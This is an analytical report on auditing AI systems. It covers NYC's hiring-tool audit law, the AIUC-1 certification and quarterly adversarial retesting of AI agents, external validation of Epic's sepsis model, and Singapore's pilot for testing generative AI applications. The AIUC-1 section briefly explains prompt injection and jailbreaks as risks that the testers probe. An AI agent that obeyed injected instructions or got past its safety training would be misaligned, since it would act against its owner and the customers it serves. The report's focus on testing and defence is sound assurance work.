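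The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, then examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. According to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the Comptroller's staff interviewed officials, read policies, made test calls to 311, the city's telephone line for complaints, and repeated the department's review of 32 companies.

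The department relied mainly on complaints, and according to Hoodline (2026) it received only two about these tools in the whole period. One reason may be that complaints did not get through. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the test calls about hiring tools never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Even with a working telephone line, I would expect few complaints, because the city asks complainants for the name and type of the tool, and an applicant who got no notice may not know that the employer used one.

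The department's review of the 32 companies was no more effective. All 32 had published audits, so the review could not catch employers that had published nothing. The department found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. The department had an enforcement workbook for such reviews and could ask the city's technology office for expert help, but DLA Piper reports that the department used neither when deciding whether companies had broken the law.

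The 17 cases remain potential violations because nobody has resolved them. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and closer review of audits. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate all of the Comptroller's cases. It also said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, which is a weak defence because it had hardly looked for any.

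### The department, the employers and the auditors

The department had some excuse. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), its head at the time told the city council that the department had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. The department had chosen to educate employers first.

Employers also have complaints. *NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection Issues Guidance on AI Regulations* (Ray, Sislak and Freedberg) notes that the city released its guidance two business days before enforcement began, after several rounds of changes to the rules. DLA Piper, which advises employers, calls the question of whether a tool is covered "highly fact-specific". An employer can reach the wrong answer in good faith, particularly if managers give a score more weight in practice than company policy allows. But the employer alone decides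 whether its tool is covered, and need not tell the city or the public that it has made that decision.

Auditors have found the law hard to apply. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, studied audits made under the law while building software to automate them. The problems they list include data requirements, data reliability and the impact ratio itself. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, a paper on AI auditing, adds that the rules leave auditors to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two competent auditors could therefore examine the same tool and publish different results.

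### Enforcement in 2026

Sam Levine became the department's commissioner in January 2026. He had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, where he had a reputation for aggressive enforcement. He first prioritized other issues; Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes early campaigns against hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. In August, Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) still said that enforcement of the hiring law would tighten if the department carried out the Comptroller's recommendations.

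By autumn, enforcement looked more likely. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October that Levine's strategy for AI emphasised enforcing existing laws. In November, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) listed algorithmic decisions among the department's priorities and described a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. It advised companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. More staff would help with the lack of expertise that Mayuga described, but the department would still have to find the employers that publish nothing.

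The city could require every employer that uses hiring software to file a short statement naming each tool and explaining why any unaudited tool doesn't need an audit. Officials could then check a sample of the explanations, and a missing audit report would no longer be ambiguous.

Other states regulate hiring tools differently. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, whether or not anyone has audited it. Connecticut's law, which draws on New York's and takes effect in October 2027, requires employers to notify applicants but not to commission audits. The Washington Legal Foundation notes that Connecticut's courts may consider evidence of bias testing when an applicant sues, so employers there will have a reason to commission audits voluntarily.

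## Certifying and retesting AI agents under AIUC-1

New York's law requires an outside auditor to do one set of calculations a year. AIUC-1, a private and voluntary scheme for AI agents, requires much more. An auditing firm examines the maker's policies and controls, and testers attack the agent with thousands of hostile inputs, then attack it again every quarter.

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to pursue a goal over several steps, choosing its own actions and using tools such as a web browser or a customer database. If the hypothetical bank's chatbot misreads a price list, it quotes a customer the wrong fee, but an agent with the same fault might take the wrong fee from her account. Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) notes that an agent typically goes through hundreds of decision cycles before a person sees the output, if anyone does.

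### The company and its standard

The scheme belongs to the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that Rune Kvist, Rajiv Dattani and Brandon Wang launched in July 2025. One of its first investors, Nat Friedman, had run GitHub when it released Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Kvist told Fortune (2025) that Copilot's customers had all been wary of adopting it because of intellectual property risks. He expects agents to create more liability than earlier tools because they are meant to do the work themselves. By September 2026 AIUC had raised $40 million, according to Neely's *AIUC $40m* (2026).

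AIUC writes the standard with outside help. Cloud Security Alliance (2026) names technical contributors from Stanford, MIT, MITRE, Google Cloud, Cisco, the law firm Orrick and the Alliance itself. A consortium of more than 250 corporate security leaders also supports the standard.

The standard has about 50 requirements in six areas. The examples below come from Schellman and from CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*.

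| Area | Examples of what the vendor has to do |
|---|---|
| Data and privacy | Control access to customer data and prevent leaks |
| Security | Defend the agent against prompt injection and jailbreaks |
| Safety | Commission outside tests for harmful outputs, and have people review flagged ones |
| Reliability | Test for hallucinations and unauthorised use of tools |
| Accountability | Name the people responsible, plan for failures, keep logs |
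| Society | Guard against use of the agent for cyber-attacks or catastrophic misuse |

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email, so that the agent follows them instead of its owner's. A jailbreak is a prompt that bypasses a model's safety training. Hallucinations are false statements that a model presents as fact.

Some requirements are mandatory and others optional, and AIUC revises the list every quarter. MCP Shield reports that the second-quarter 2026 update made monitoring third-party access mandatory, because outside tools and agents can now connect to an agent while it is running. The update also extended the authentication rules to connections between agents. Two agents certified six months apart may therefore have met different requirements, so a buyer needs to know which version of the standard applied and which optional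 requirements the vendor took on.

The requirements also differ in how much they demand. According to CompliancePoint, the requirement in the last area is to "implement or document" guardrails, which suggests that a written description may be enough. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser therefore advises buyers to look closely at the testing behind the safety and society areas.

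### From scoping to certificate

The vendor first decides which agent to put forward. Schellman says that companies with several agents typically start with those that act most independently, handle the most sensitive data or could do the most harm. The audit process then takes most companies four to eight weeks.

AIUC's staff compare the company's policies, technical documents and safeguards with the standard and help it fill the gaps, for example by updating policies or building missing safeguards. Then they test the agent with attacks modelled on real incidents, looking for problems such as hallucinations, successful prompt injections, data leaks, unsafe use of tools and harmful outputs. Schellman, an auditing firm, says the auditor examines the evidence last, but Sensiba, another auditing firm, reviews it before the tests.

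AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. The auditing firm collects evidence about the company's controls and writes the report. BSI, which also audits for the scheme, calls its part the "Operational Controls Audit" in its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. A vendor that buys insurance also deals with the established insurers that back AIUC's policies.

After certification, AIUC repeats the attacks every quarter, and the operational, legal and technical controls are reviewed once a year. Zeltser points out that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so a buyer should ask for the results of the latest quarterly test.

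ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers may not advise their clients on AI management, but AIUC helps a vendor repair its safeguards and then judges whether the repairs work. Schellman stresses that it acts only as an assessor, never as a consultant. That separation protects the independence of the audit of controls, but not of the adversarial tests, which are the main thing AIUC-1 adds to older certificates.

### Who accredits the auditors

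Auditing firms advertise that they are accredited for AIUC-1. Zeltser says that AIUC itself accredits them, which fits how the firms describe their own credentials. Readers could easily confuse this with accreditation from a national body such as ANAB, which the same firms often mention nearby. BSI's accreditations from ANAB, UKAS and RvA, the Dutch accreditation body, are for ISO/IEC 42001, and so is the ANAB accreditation that Sensiba describes. Sensiba first held provisional status for AIUC-1 and announced full accreditation on 4 November 2026.

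AIUC writes the standard, does much of the checking and approves the auditors who do the rest, whereas separate organisations usually hold these roles. Some other scheme owners also approve their own assessors. For example, the payment card industry's security council qualifies the firms that check shops and banks against its standard. But no outside body confirms that AIUC-1 auditors or AIUC's own testers are competent.

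### What a clean test shows

Fieldguide (2026), which makes AI software for auditors and holds an AIUC-1 certificate, says that certification involves "thousands of adversarial scenarios". A simple calculation shows how much risk can remain even after that many tests.

Suppose the testers run *n* independent trials and the agent fails none of them. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

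**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n**

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*.

With 5,000 clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/5,000, or 0.06%. An agent that handles 100,000 conversations a day could fail in 60 of them and still have a one-in-twenty chance of passing all 5,000 trials. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but the test can't establish that. Testers would need about 300,000 clean trials to lower the bound to one failure a day.

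The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. Testers often reword one attack many times, however. If the 5,000 trials consist of 100 attacks with 50 wordings each, and the agent either resists all the wordings of an attack or falls for all of them, only 100 trials are independent, and the bound rises to 3%. The bound is also higher for any single kind of failure. If the testers divide 5,000 trials equally among five kinds, including data leaks, a clean result gives a bound of 0.3% for leaks.

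A more basic difficulty is that testers choose inputs they expect to cause trouble, while most customers ask ordinary questions, so adversarial trials are not a random sample of use. Suppose an agent handles 100,000 conversations a day and one in 1,000 is an attack of the kind the testers tried. With a failure rate of 0.06%, about one of those 100 daily attacks would succeed every 17 days. The test provides little evidence of how often the agent gets something wrong in the other 99,900 conversations, so the bank's chatbot could resist every attack and still get 12% of mortgage questions wrong.

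The attacks may also change. AIUC derives its scenarios from past incidents, but a real attacker can vary an approach until something works, and will look for weaknesses nobody has reported. A low failure rate against known attacks is therefore only weak evidence that an agent would resist a determined attacker using a new one.

A certified agent may not have passed every trial, either. Schellman's description of the process mentions no pass mark, and the scheme may well allow some failures. With one failure in 5,000 trials, the upper bound is about 0.09%, and with five it is about 0.21%, or 210 failures a day at the same volume. A buyer should ask how many trials AIUC ran, how many the agent failed and what the failures were.

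Quarterly retests are useful mainly because agents change. Four clean rounds of 5,000 trials would amount to 20,000 trials of the same agent only if it had stayed the same all year. A new round can detect a large deterioration. If an update raises the failure rate to 0.1%, the chance of another clean round is under 1%. But if the rate rises to 0.01%, or ten failures a day in the example, the agent will pass all 5,000 trials about 61% of the time. An agent updated the day after a retest could also handle some nine million conversations before the next one, though the gap between retests is still much shorter than the year between ISO/IEC 42001 audits.

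### What the vendor controls

According to Zeltser, AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one and which one to certify. The vendor also chooses the tools, data and setting. Suppose the bank's supplier sells an agent in two versions, one that only answers questions about cards and one that can also issue refunds. The supplier could submit only the first and advertise that it holds AIUC-1 certification. The certificate would be genuine but would not cover the version that can lose the bank money.

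Schellman would reply that assessors start by defining the scope, and that companies usually begin with their riskiest agents. But this is only a custom, and a vendor under commercial pressure may prefer the agent most likely to pass. A buyer can check that the report names the agent, tools, model version and data flows the buyer will use. If the report refers only to "the agent", Zeltser expects that the certificate will usually not cover the buyer's version.

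The vendor also chooses the auditing firm and pays for the audit, as in most certification. Zeltser, who has written about compliance certificates for years, thinks competition for repeat business could make auditors less strict about evidence and documents. He sees the same problem in the market for SOC 2, an older kind of security report. AIUC-1 partly limits this problem because the auditing firms don't run the attacks, so a vendor gets the same testers whichever firm it hires. The reliability of the tests therefore depends on AIUC.

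### Insurance as an incentive

AIUC writes the standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance to the companies that pass. Zeltser cites the security commentator Zack Korman, who argues that this creates conflicts of interest at every step. If AIUC fails an agent, it may lose both a certification client and an insurance customer.

Zeltser compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds, and the agencies inflated the ratings. AIUC sees the agencies more favourably. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with Kvist, says AIUC modelled its standard partly on Moody's ratings.

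AIUC's founders answer that, unlike the rating agencies, AIUC would lose money on claims against certified agents. The policy for ElevenLabs, a company that makes AI voices, covers financial losses from hallucinations and data leaks. Suppose AIUC charges $100,000 a year for a policy that pays up to $5 million, and the tests suggest a 1% chance of a full claim each year. The expected cost is $50,000, so the policy is profitable. If careless testing has hidden a true chance of 4%, the expected cost is $200,000, and AIUC loses $100,000 a year on average. An auditor on a fixed fee would lose nothing directly, although its reputation might suffer.

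The argument has merit, but its strength depends on how much of the loss AIUC keeps. Established insurers back the policies. If they took 90% of the premiums and paid 90% of the claims in the example, AIUC's own expected loss would be only $10,000 a year, and the fees from certifying a doubtful client might easily exceed that. The established insurers would then have more reason than AIUC to insist on good tests, and they could stop backing AIUC if claims were higher than it had predicted. That might be a better safeguard than AIUC's own exposure, if the insurers examine the tests closely.

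Insurance also gives AIUC no financial reason to worry about uninsured harm. A vendor can hold a certificate without buying a policy, and policies have limits and exclusions. Neely says AIUC's premise is that a $20 coding agent can cause $200 million of damage. An insurer whose policy pays at most $5 million has no financial interest in preventing the other $195 million of damage. The same is true of harm to people who never claim, perhaps because they don't know that an agent leaked their data.

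Insurers can misjudge risk even when their own money is at stake. Before 2008, AIG and several specialist bond insurers guaranteed mortgage securities and badly misjudged the risk. Car insurers can learn from millions of accidents, but AI agents have a short history. One flaw in a widely used model could also produce claims from many customers at once.

AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes compulsory liability insurance as an alternative to letting AI developers choose their own safety auditors. Under AIUC-1, vendors still choose their auditor, and insurance is voluntary. A vendor that expects to cause large losses can therefore get certified without buying insurance, so a buyer should ask whether a certified agent is also insured, who carries the risk and what the policy excludes.

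### The joint offering with AICPA

Many business customers already demand a SOC 2 report from their software suppliers. In the report, a licensed independent accountant gives an opinion on the supplier's controls over its information systems, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a given date, and a Type 2 report also covers how they worked over a period.

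In October 2026, AICPA and AIUC announced an offering that combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1. In *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, Bramwell (2026) reports their claim that it is the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents. The two complement each other because they cover different weaknesses. For the bank's agent, a SOC 2 auditor would check which employees can open the customer database, while AIUC-1 testers would try to persuade the agent to disclose customer data to a stranger. Companies could already get both. Fieldguide, for example, held a SOC 2 Type 2 report and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate before it added AIUC-1.

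AICPA also provides professional oversight that AIUC lacks. Accountancy firms review one another's work, and CertPro reports that AICPA planned to expand its supervision of these reviews for SOC 2 work from June 2026. Because that oversight applies to the accountants' SOC 2 work, it would not by itself show whether AIUC's attacks were difficult enough or its failures properly counted.

Zeltser traces his objections about scope and the choice of auditor to SOC 2, so a buyer who receives both AIUC-1 and SOC 2 reports has to check the scope of each. The SOC 2 criteria may also change soon. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) describes a public consultation on revising them, which is open until mid-January, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

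### Independent evidence

Most published writing about AIUC-1 comes from organisations with a commercial interest in it. Schellman, Sensiba and BSI charge for audits, and Fieldguide and KPMG advertise their own certificates. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, is not disinterested either, because it contributed to the standard and now lets certified companies display an AIUC-1 trustmark in its public register of cloud and AI providers. These organisations are good sources for how the scheme works, but their praise is weak evidence of its quality.

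Independent comment is thinner and more reserved. When AIUC launched, Konrad (2025) found in *Can Insurance Help AI Startups Grow?* that start-up founders had mixed reactions to the certificate. arc42's *AIUC-1*, an entry in a reference work on software quality, calls the scheme an "attempt of an" AI agent standard. Zeltser, whose analysis is the most detailed, concludes that buyers should treat a report as useful evidence that someone tested agent-specific controls. However, he examined the scheme's structure and did not test any certified agents.

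No independent study appears to have measured whether certified agents fail less often than uncertified ones. Researchers could compare certified agents with similar uncertified ones by attacking both with new scenarios, without knowing which were which. AIUC will also collect its own evidence as insurance claims come in. If it published the number of agents insured, the claims paid and those agents' earlier test results, outsiders could check whether the tests had predicted the losses.

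## The Epic sepsis model and how it performed in hospitals

There is plenty of independent evidence about the Epic Sepsis Model, unlike AIUC-1. The model warns hospital staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. Its developer tested the first version and reported good results. That version did worse at most of the hospitals where outsiders later tested it, and its performance varied widely between hospitals.

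### How the model works

Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages the organs. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it. Early treatment saves lives. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which mortality was 4% higher for each hour that treatment was delayed. But the first symptoms are vague, and doctors often recognise sepsis late.

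The American company Epic Systems sells electronic health record software and added the sepsis model to it in 2018. The first version is a formula that adds up weighted items from a patient's record, such as age, test results and medication, and converts the total into a score. The software recalculates the score about every 15 minutes. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic developed the formula from more than 400,000 patient visits or stays at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

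Each hospital chooses a threshold, and the software issues an alert when a patient's score reaches it. In two emergency departments in Houston, the threshold was 6, and a warning popped up when a doctor or nurse opened the chart of a patient whose score had reached it (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, 2024). In 2021 the model had 170 customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

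Epic reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. The curve plots the share of sepsis cases caught against the share of patients without sepsis who are wrongly flagged, at every threshold. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) describes the area under it as the probability that the model ranks a patient with the condition above one without it. Suppose two patients with sepsis score 8 and 5, and two without it score 6 and 3. If each patient with sepsis is paired with each patient without it, the one with sepsis scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the area is 0.75. A perfect model would have an area of 1, and random guessing 0.5.

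### The University of Michigan study

In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published in JAMA Internal Medicine what they described as the first independent validation of the model. They examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at the university's health system between December 2018 and October 2019. They counted a stay as sepsis if it met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or if the patient had a diagnosis code for sepsis plus two signs of inflammation and one of organ dysfunction within six hours. By this definition, 2,552 stays, or 7%, involved sepsis.

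The area under the curve was 0.63, well below Epic's range. At a threshold of 6, which Epic's recommendations allowed, the model produced alerts in 18% of hospital stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. Its sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases that set off an alert, was therefore 33%. Its specificity, the share of patients without sepsis who set off no alert, was 83%. Its positive predictive value, the share of alerts that correctly identified sepsis, was 12%.

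Most of the model's alerts are wrong, despite its 83% specificity, because most patients don't have sepsis. Of 10,000 stays, 700 involve sepsis, and the model detects 33% of these, or 231. The other 9,300 don't involve sepsis, but 17% of them set off an alert, which makes 1,581 false alarms. So 231 of the 1,812 alerts are right, or about one in eight.

The negative predictive value, the share of patients without an alert who did not have sepsis, was 95%. That is only two percentage points higher than the share of all patients who did not have sepsis, 93%.

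### The effect of prevalence

Prevalence is the share of patients who have the condition. If sensitivity and specificity stay at Michigan's levels, the value of an alert depends heavily on it:

| Prevalence | True alerts per 10,000 stays | False alerts per 10,000 stays | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 66 | 1,666 | 4% |
| 7% | 231 | 1,581 | 13% |
| 18% | 594 | 1,394 | 30% |

This range of prevalence is realistic. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019), an early test in Colorado, reported a prevalence of 18%, while some hospitals in later studies had about 2%. A vendor that tested a model on very ill patients could report a positive predictive value of 30%, and a hospital with healthier patients would get 4% from the same model, even if no one had made a mistake.

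In practice, sensitivity and specificity vary between groups of patients. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the model's second version at three hospitals near Boston. Sepsis was ten times as common in patients over 69 as in those under 34 (7.0% against 0.7%). If sensitivity and specificity had been the same for both groups, alerts about the older patients would have been right far more often. They were right less often, 14% of the time against 23%, because the model raised false alarms for 32% of older patients without sepsis and for under 1% of younger ones. Older patients are more likely to have abnormal test results for reasons other than sepsis.

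### What counts as sepsis

Part of the gap between Epic's and Michigan's results came from the definition of sepsis. Epic had used billing codes to decide which patients had it, although hospitals differ in how they bill. It had also set the onset at the time a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. "We differ in our definition of the onset and timing of sepsis," Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, told the University of Michigan. He didn't accuse Epic of getting its analysis wrong. A 746-bed trauma centre that also identified sepsis from diagnosis codes got an area under the curve of 0.83, equal to Epic's best figure.

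Dutta and colleagues later measured how much the definition of sepsis matters by scoring the second version of the model on the same 198,494 encounters in Massachusetts under three standard definitions. The CDC's definition gave 3,881 cases and an area under the curve of 0.85. Sepsis-3, which researchers mostly use, gave 5,832 cases and 0.89, and the definition behind Medicare's quality measure gave 2,366 cases and 0.94. Although the area was highest under the Medicare definition, alerts were right less often than under Sepsis-3 (about 7% against 11%, at thresholds that balanced missed cases against false alarms), because fewer patients counted as having sepsis.

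The share of alerts counted as correct also depends on the time limit. In Houston, 7.6% of alerts were correct if sepsis had to begin within the next six hours. The figure rose to 31% when Ostermayer and colleagues counted sepsis at any point in the visit or stay, but that includes many patients whose alert came after sepsis had begun, too late to predict it.

### Different patients

Epic developed the first version using data from three health systems, and other hospitals treat different patient populations. The Houston patients were mostly Hispanic or Black and had low incomes, which Ostermayer and colleagues think contributed to the model's poor results there. But they can't separate this effect from other differences, because their study also used a different definition of sepsis and covered only emergency departments.

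A study of nine hospitals in one network gives better evidence, because the same researchers tested the same model at each. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. The two hospitals with the most sepsis, about 12% of stays, had areas under the curve of only 0.54 and 0.56. Two with less than 5% reached 0.72. Cancer patients without sepsis may have fevers and abnormal blood counts, which makes them harder for the model to distinguish from patients with sepsis.

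Which patients a study includes can change the result, even within one health system. In Massachusetts, 68% of the encounters were visits to an emergency department by people who then went home. Hardly any of them had sepsis, and most must have been easy to rank below a patient who did. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, the area under the curve was 0.89 for all encounters but 0.75 for patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department. The lower figure is more relevant to a hospital that wants alerts mainly for its wards.

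Patel and colleagues pooled 11 published results for the first version and got an area under the curve of 0.65. All 11 were below Epic's range. Nine came from the same network and the other two from Michigan, so they are weaker evidence than results from 11 separate networks would be. Outside tests of another Epic model, the Deterioration Index, nearly matched the company's own result. The index predicts whether a patient will need intensive care or die, and its pooled area was 0.79, compared with Epic's 0.80.

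### Alerts that follow the doctor's suspicion

An early warning of sepsis is useful only if it comes before the doctor suspects it. The first version of the model used antibiotics as an input. For example, a doctor might suspect sepsis at noon and order a blood culture and antibiotics. At 12:15 the software recalculates the score, which now reflects the antibiotics, and an alert appears. The doctor learns nothing from the alert, but a researcher who later compares scores with diagnoses may count it as a success.

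University of Michigan researchers tested the Epic sepsis model on the records of 77,000 patients. The university's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers used scores from the whole hospital stay. That fell to 62% when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, hardly better than a coin toss, when they used only scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

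In Colorado, the score reached the threshold a median of seven hours after the first lactate test, a blood test that doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. In Houston, the median warning time was zero minutes. These results are more damaging than an area under the curve of 0.63, because a model with that area could still be useful if it caught patients whom doctors had overlooked.

### Too many alerts

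Staff who find that seven in eight alerts are wrong may stop taking them seriously, which is known as alert fatigue. Patients whom the model correctly flags then get no benefit from the alerts, although the model's measured accuracy hasn't changed.

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that the University of Michigan paused the model's alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses complained that there were too many. The model may have become less accurate, since Epic had developed it before COVID-19. But even correct alerts can disrupt work when a hospital has more very ill patients than its staff can look after.

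### Epic's reply

Epic said in 2021 that the Michigan researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. It said they had chosen a low threshold, which suited a rapid response team that wanted to check many patients, and that a higher one would be better for ordinary doctors and nurses. Epic also denied that the model was secret, saying that customers' administrators can see the full formula.

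Epic was right that no single threshold suits every team, but a different threshold would not have changed the area under the curve of 0.63, which is calculated across all thresholds. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would have missed more sepsis cases than the 67% it already missed.

Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes a further argument from Epic, that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. These patients had sepsis and set off an alert, but had not received antibiotics in time. Earlier treatment might have saved some of them. However, staff would have had to respond to alerts in 6,971 hospital stays to find them, or 38 stays per patient.

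### The second version

Epic released a second version of the model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Epic trained it on the Sepsis-3 definition and lets hospitals retrain it on their own records. Epic's own tests gave areas under the curve of 0.83 to 0.86.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the updated model on 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had each tuned it to local data. For a fair comparison, the researchers set each system's threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

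| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold needed | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Alerts that were right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

This time the results were fairly close to Epic's figures, and the second version performed better than the first at every site. It did nearly as well on scores from before clinicians first acted, with areas under the curve of 0.80 to 0.90. For the cases it caught, the median warning time before clinicians acted ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours.

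The thresholds are a good reason to test the model locally. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught far fewer than 60% of its cases. Michigan also had to leave out 30% of its sepsis cases because the patients met the criteria within an hour of arrival, before the blood count the model needs was available. Even the first version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 at the four sites, so the model that did badly in 2021 can look good with other patients and another definition of sepsis.

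Tuttle and colleagues tested the second version without local tuning. They first used the usual method, which takes each patient's highest score, from the eight hours before onset for those with sepsis and from the whole stay for the others. This gave an area under the curve of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. But staff see alerts one at a time, as they happen. When the researchers went through each stay hour by hour and checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the area fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

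Dutta and colleagues also evaluated individual predictions over eight hours and got 0.84. Their model was tuned, which may explain part of the difference. The method probably explains some of the rest. Tuttle and colleagues compared patients at the same hour of their stays, so the fact that sepsis is most common soon after arrival could not raise the model's score.

Researchers also disagree about how to reduce the number of alerts. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing further alerts about a patient for a period after the first, such as eight hours. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated this, the area under the curve fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later correct alerts.

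Vaidya, a health technology journalist, reported in 2026 that Epic responded to the pooled results for the first version by saying that most of the studies concerned its first-generation models and that the current one allows local tuning. That is true, but more than 100 organisations still used the original sepsis model in August 2025. It is also uncertain whether the new version saves lives, because the four-system study was not designed to measure deaths.

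### What to settle before a local test

Hospitals often install models like Epic's without testing them first. A hospital that does test a model should write down its main choices about how to run the test before anyone sees the results, because the share of the same alerts counted as correct can be 8% or 31%, depending on the researchers' counting method.

A hospital testing the model first has to define sepsis, including when it begins. Doctors should read a sample of charts to check that the computer applies the definition sensibly. The hospital then has to decide which patients the alerts are for, and report results for them separately from people who go home the same day. It should discard every score produced after the first order for a culture, a lactate test or antibiotics, and count false alerts as staff would see them, with any alert silencing switched on.

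The hospital should choose the threshold using data from one period and measure the results in a later one, so that it doesn't pick a threshold that only happened to work well on the first set of data. To measure a sensitivity of about 60% to within five percentage points, it needs roughly 370 sepsis cases. If 3.3% of patients develop sepsis, as in the Boston test, that means about 11,000 encounters, which a large hospital has in a month or two but a small one may not have in a year. Small hospitals could pool their data, although the New York bias audits show how pooling can hide a problem at one of them.

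During the test, nobody on the wards should see the model's scores, as was the case in Massachusetts. Live alerts can prompt doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that researchers use to decide who had sepsis, which makes the model look more accurate than it is. The hospital also needs to agree with its nurses on how many alerts they can handle in a shift, and decide in advance which results would lead it to leave the model switched off.

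## Testing applications in their setting in Singapore and at NIST

A hospital testing a sepsis model can compare each score with what later happened to the patient. Generative AI applications, which write text in response to a request, are seldom this easy to check. For example, there are many acceptable ways to summarise a medical report, and someone has to decide which omissions matter. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and NIST in the United States have both run trials of ways to test these applications. Singapore's trial tested real products, but mostly with simulated users or artificial data, while NIST had human testers carry out invented tasks.

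### Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot

IMDA and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the pilot in February 2025. The main report by AI Verify Foundation (2025) describes how 17 organisations that deploy generative AI worked with 16 specialist testing firms. Some found their own partners, and the foundation matched the rest. The applications included a coding assistant, a tool for screening job candidates and a chatbot about road safety. Twelve of the 17 applications were for staff rather than the public, and in 12 a person worked alongside the AI and could catch its mistakes.

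AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* lists five ground rules:

1. The application uses at least one large language model or multimodal model (one that also handles images or sound).
2. It is live or intended to go live, so proofs of concept don't qualify.
3. The exercise is a technical test, not a check of compliance with procedures.
4. The testers examine the application, not just the model underneath.
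5. The testers come from outside the organisations that built or deployed it.

The foundation gave context and complexity as its two reasons for testing applications and not only models. Context determines how much error is acceptable, since a hospital can tolerate far fewer invented facts than a staff helpdesk. Complexity adds places where things can go wrong, because an application connects a model to databases, business processes and older software. Resaro's *Evaluating Accuracy and Preventing Misuse in a GenAI Anti-Money Laundering Assistant* reports, without giving figures, that the same model could pass hallucination tests in one system and fail them in another, depending on its instructions and the subject.

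### A hospital's colonoscopy summaries

Changi General Hospital built an application that reads colonoscopy reports and the laboratory reports on any tissue removed. It extracts eight facts, such as the number and size of polyps, and uses American guidelines to recommend when the patient should return. If it gets a fact wrong, a patient may wait too long for the next examination.

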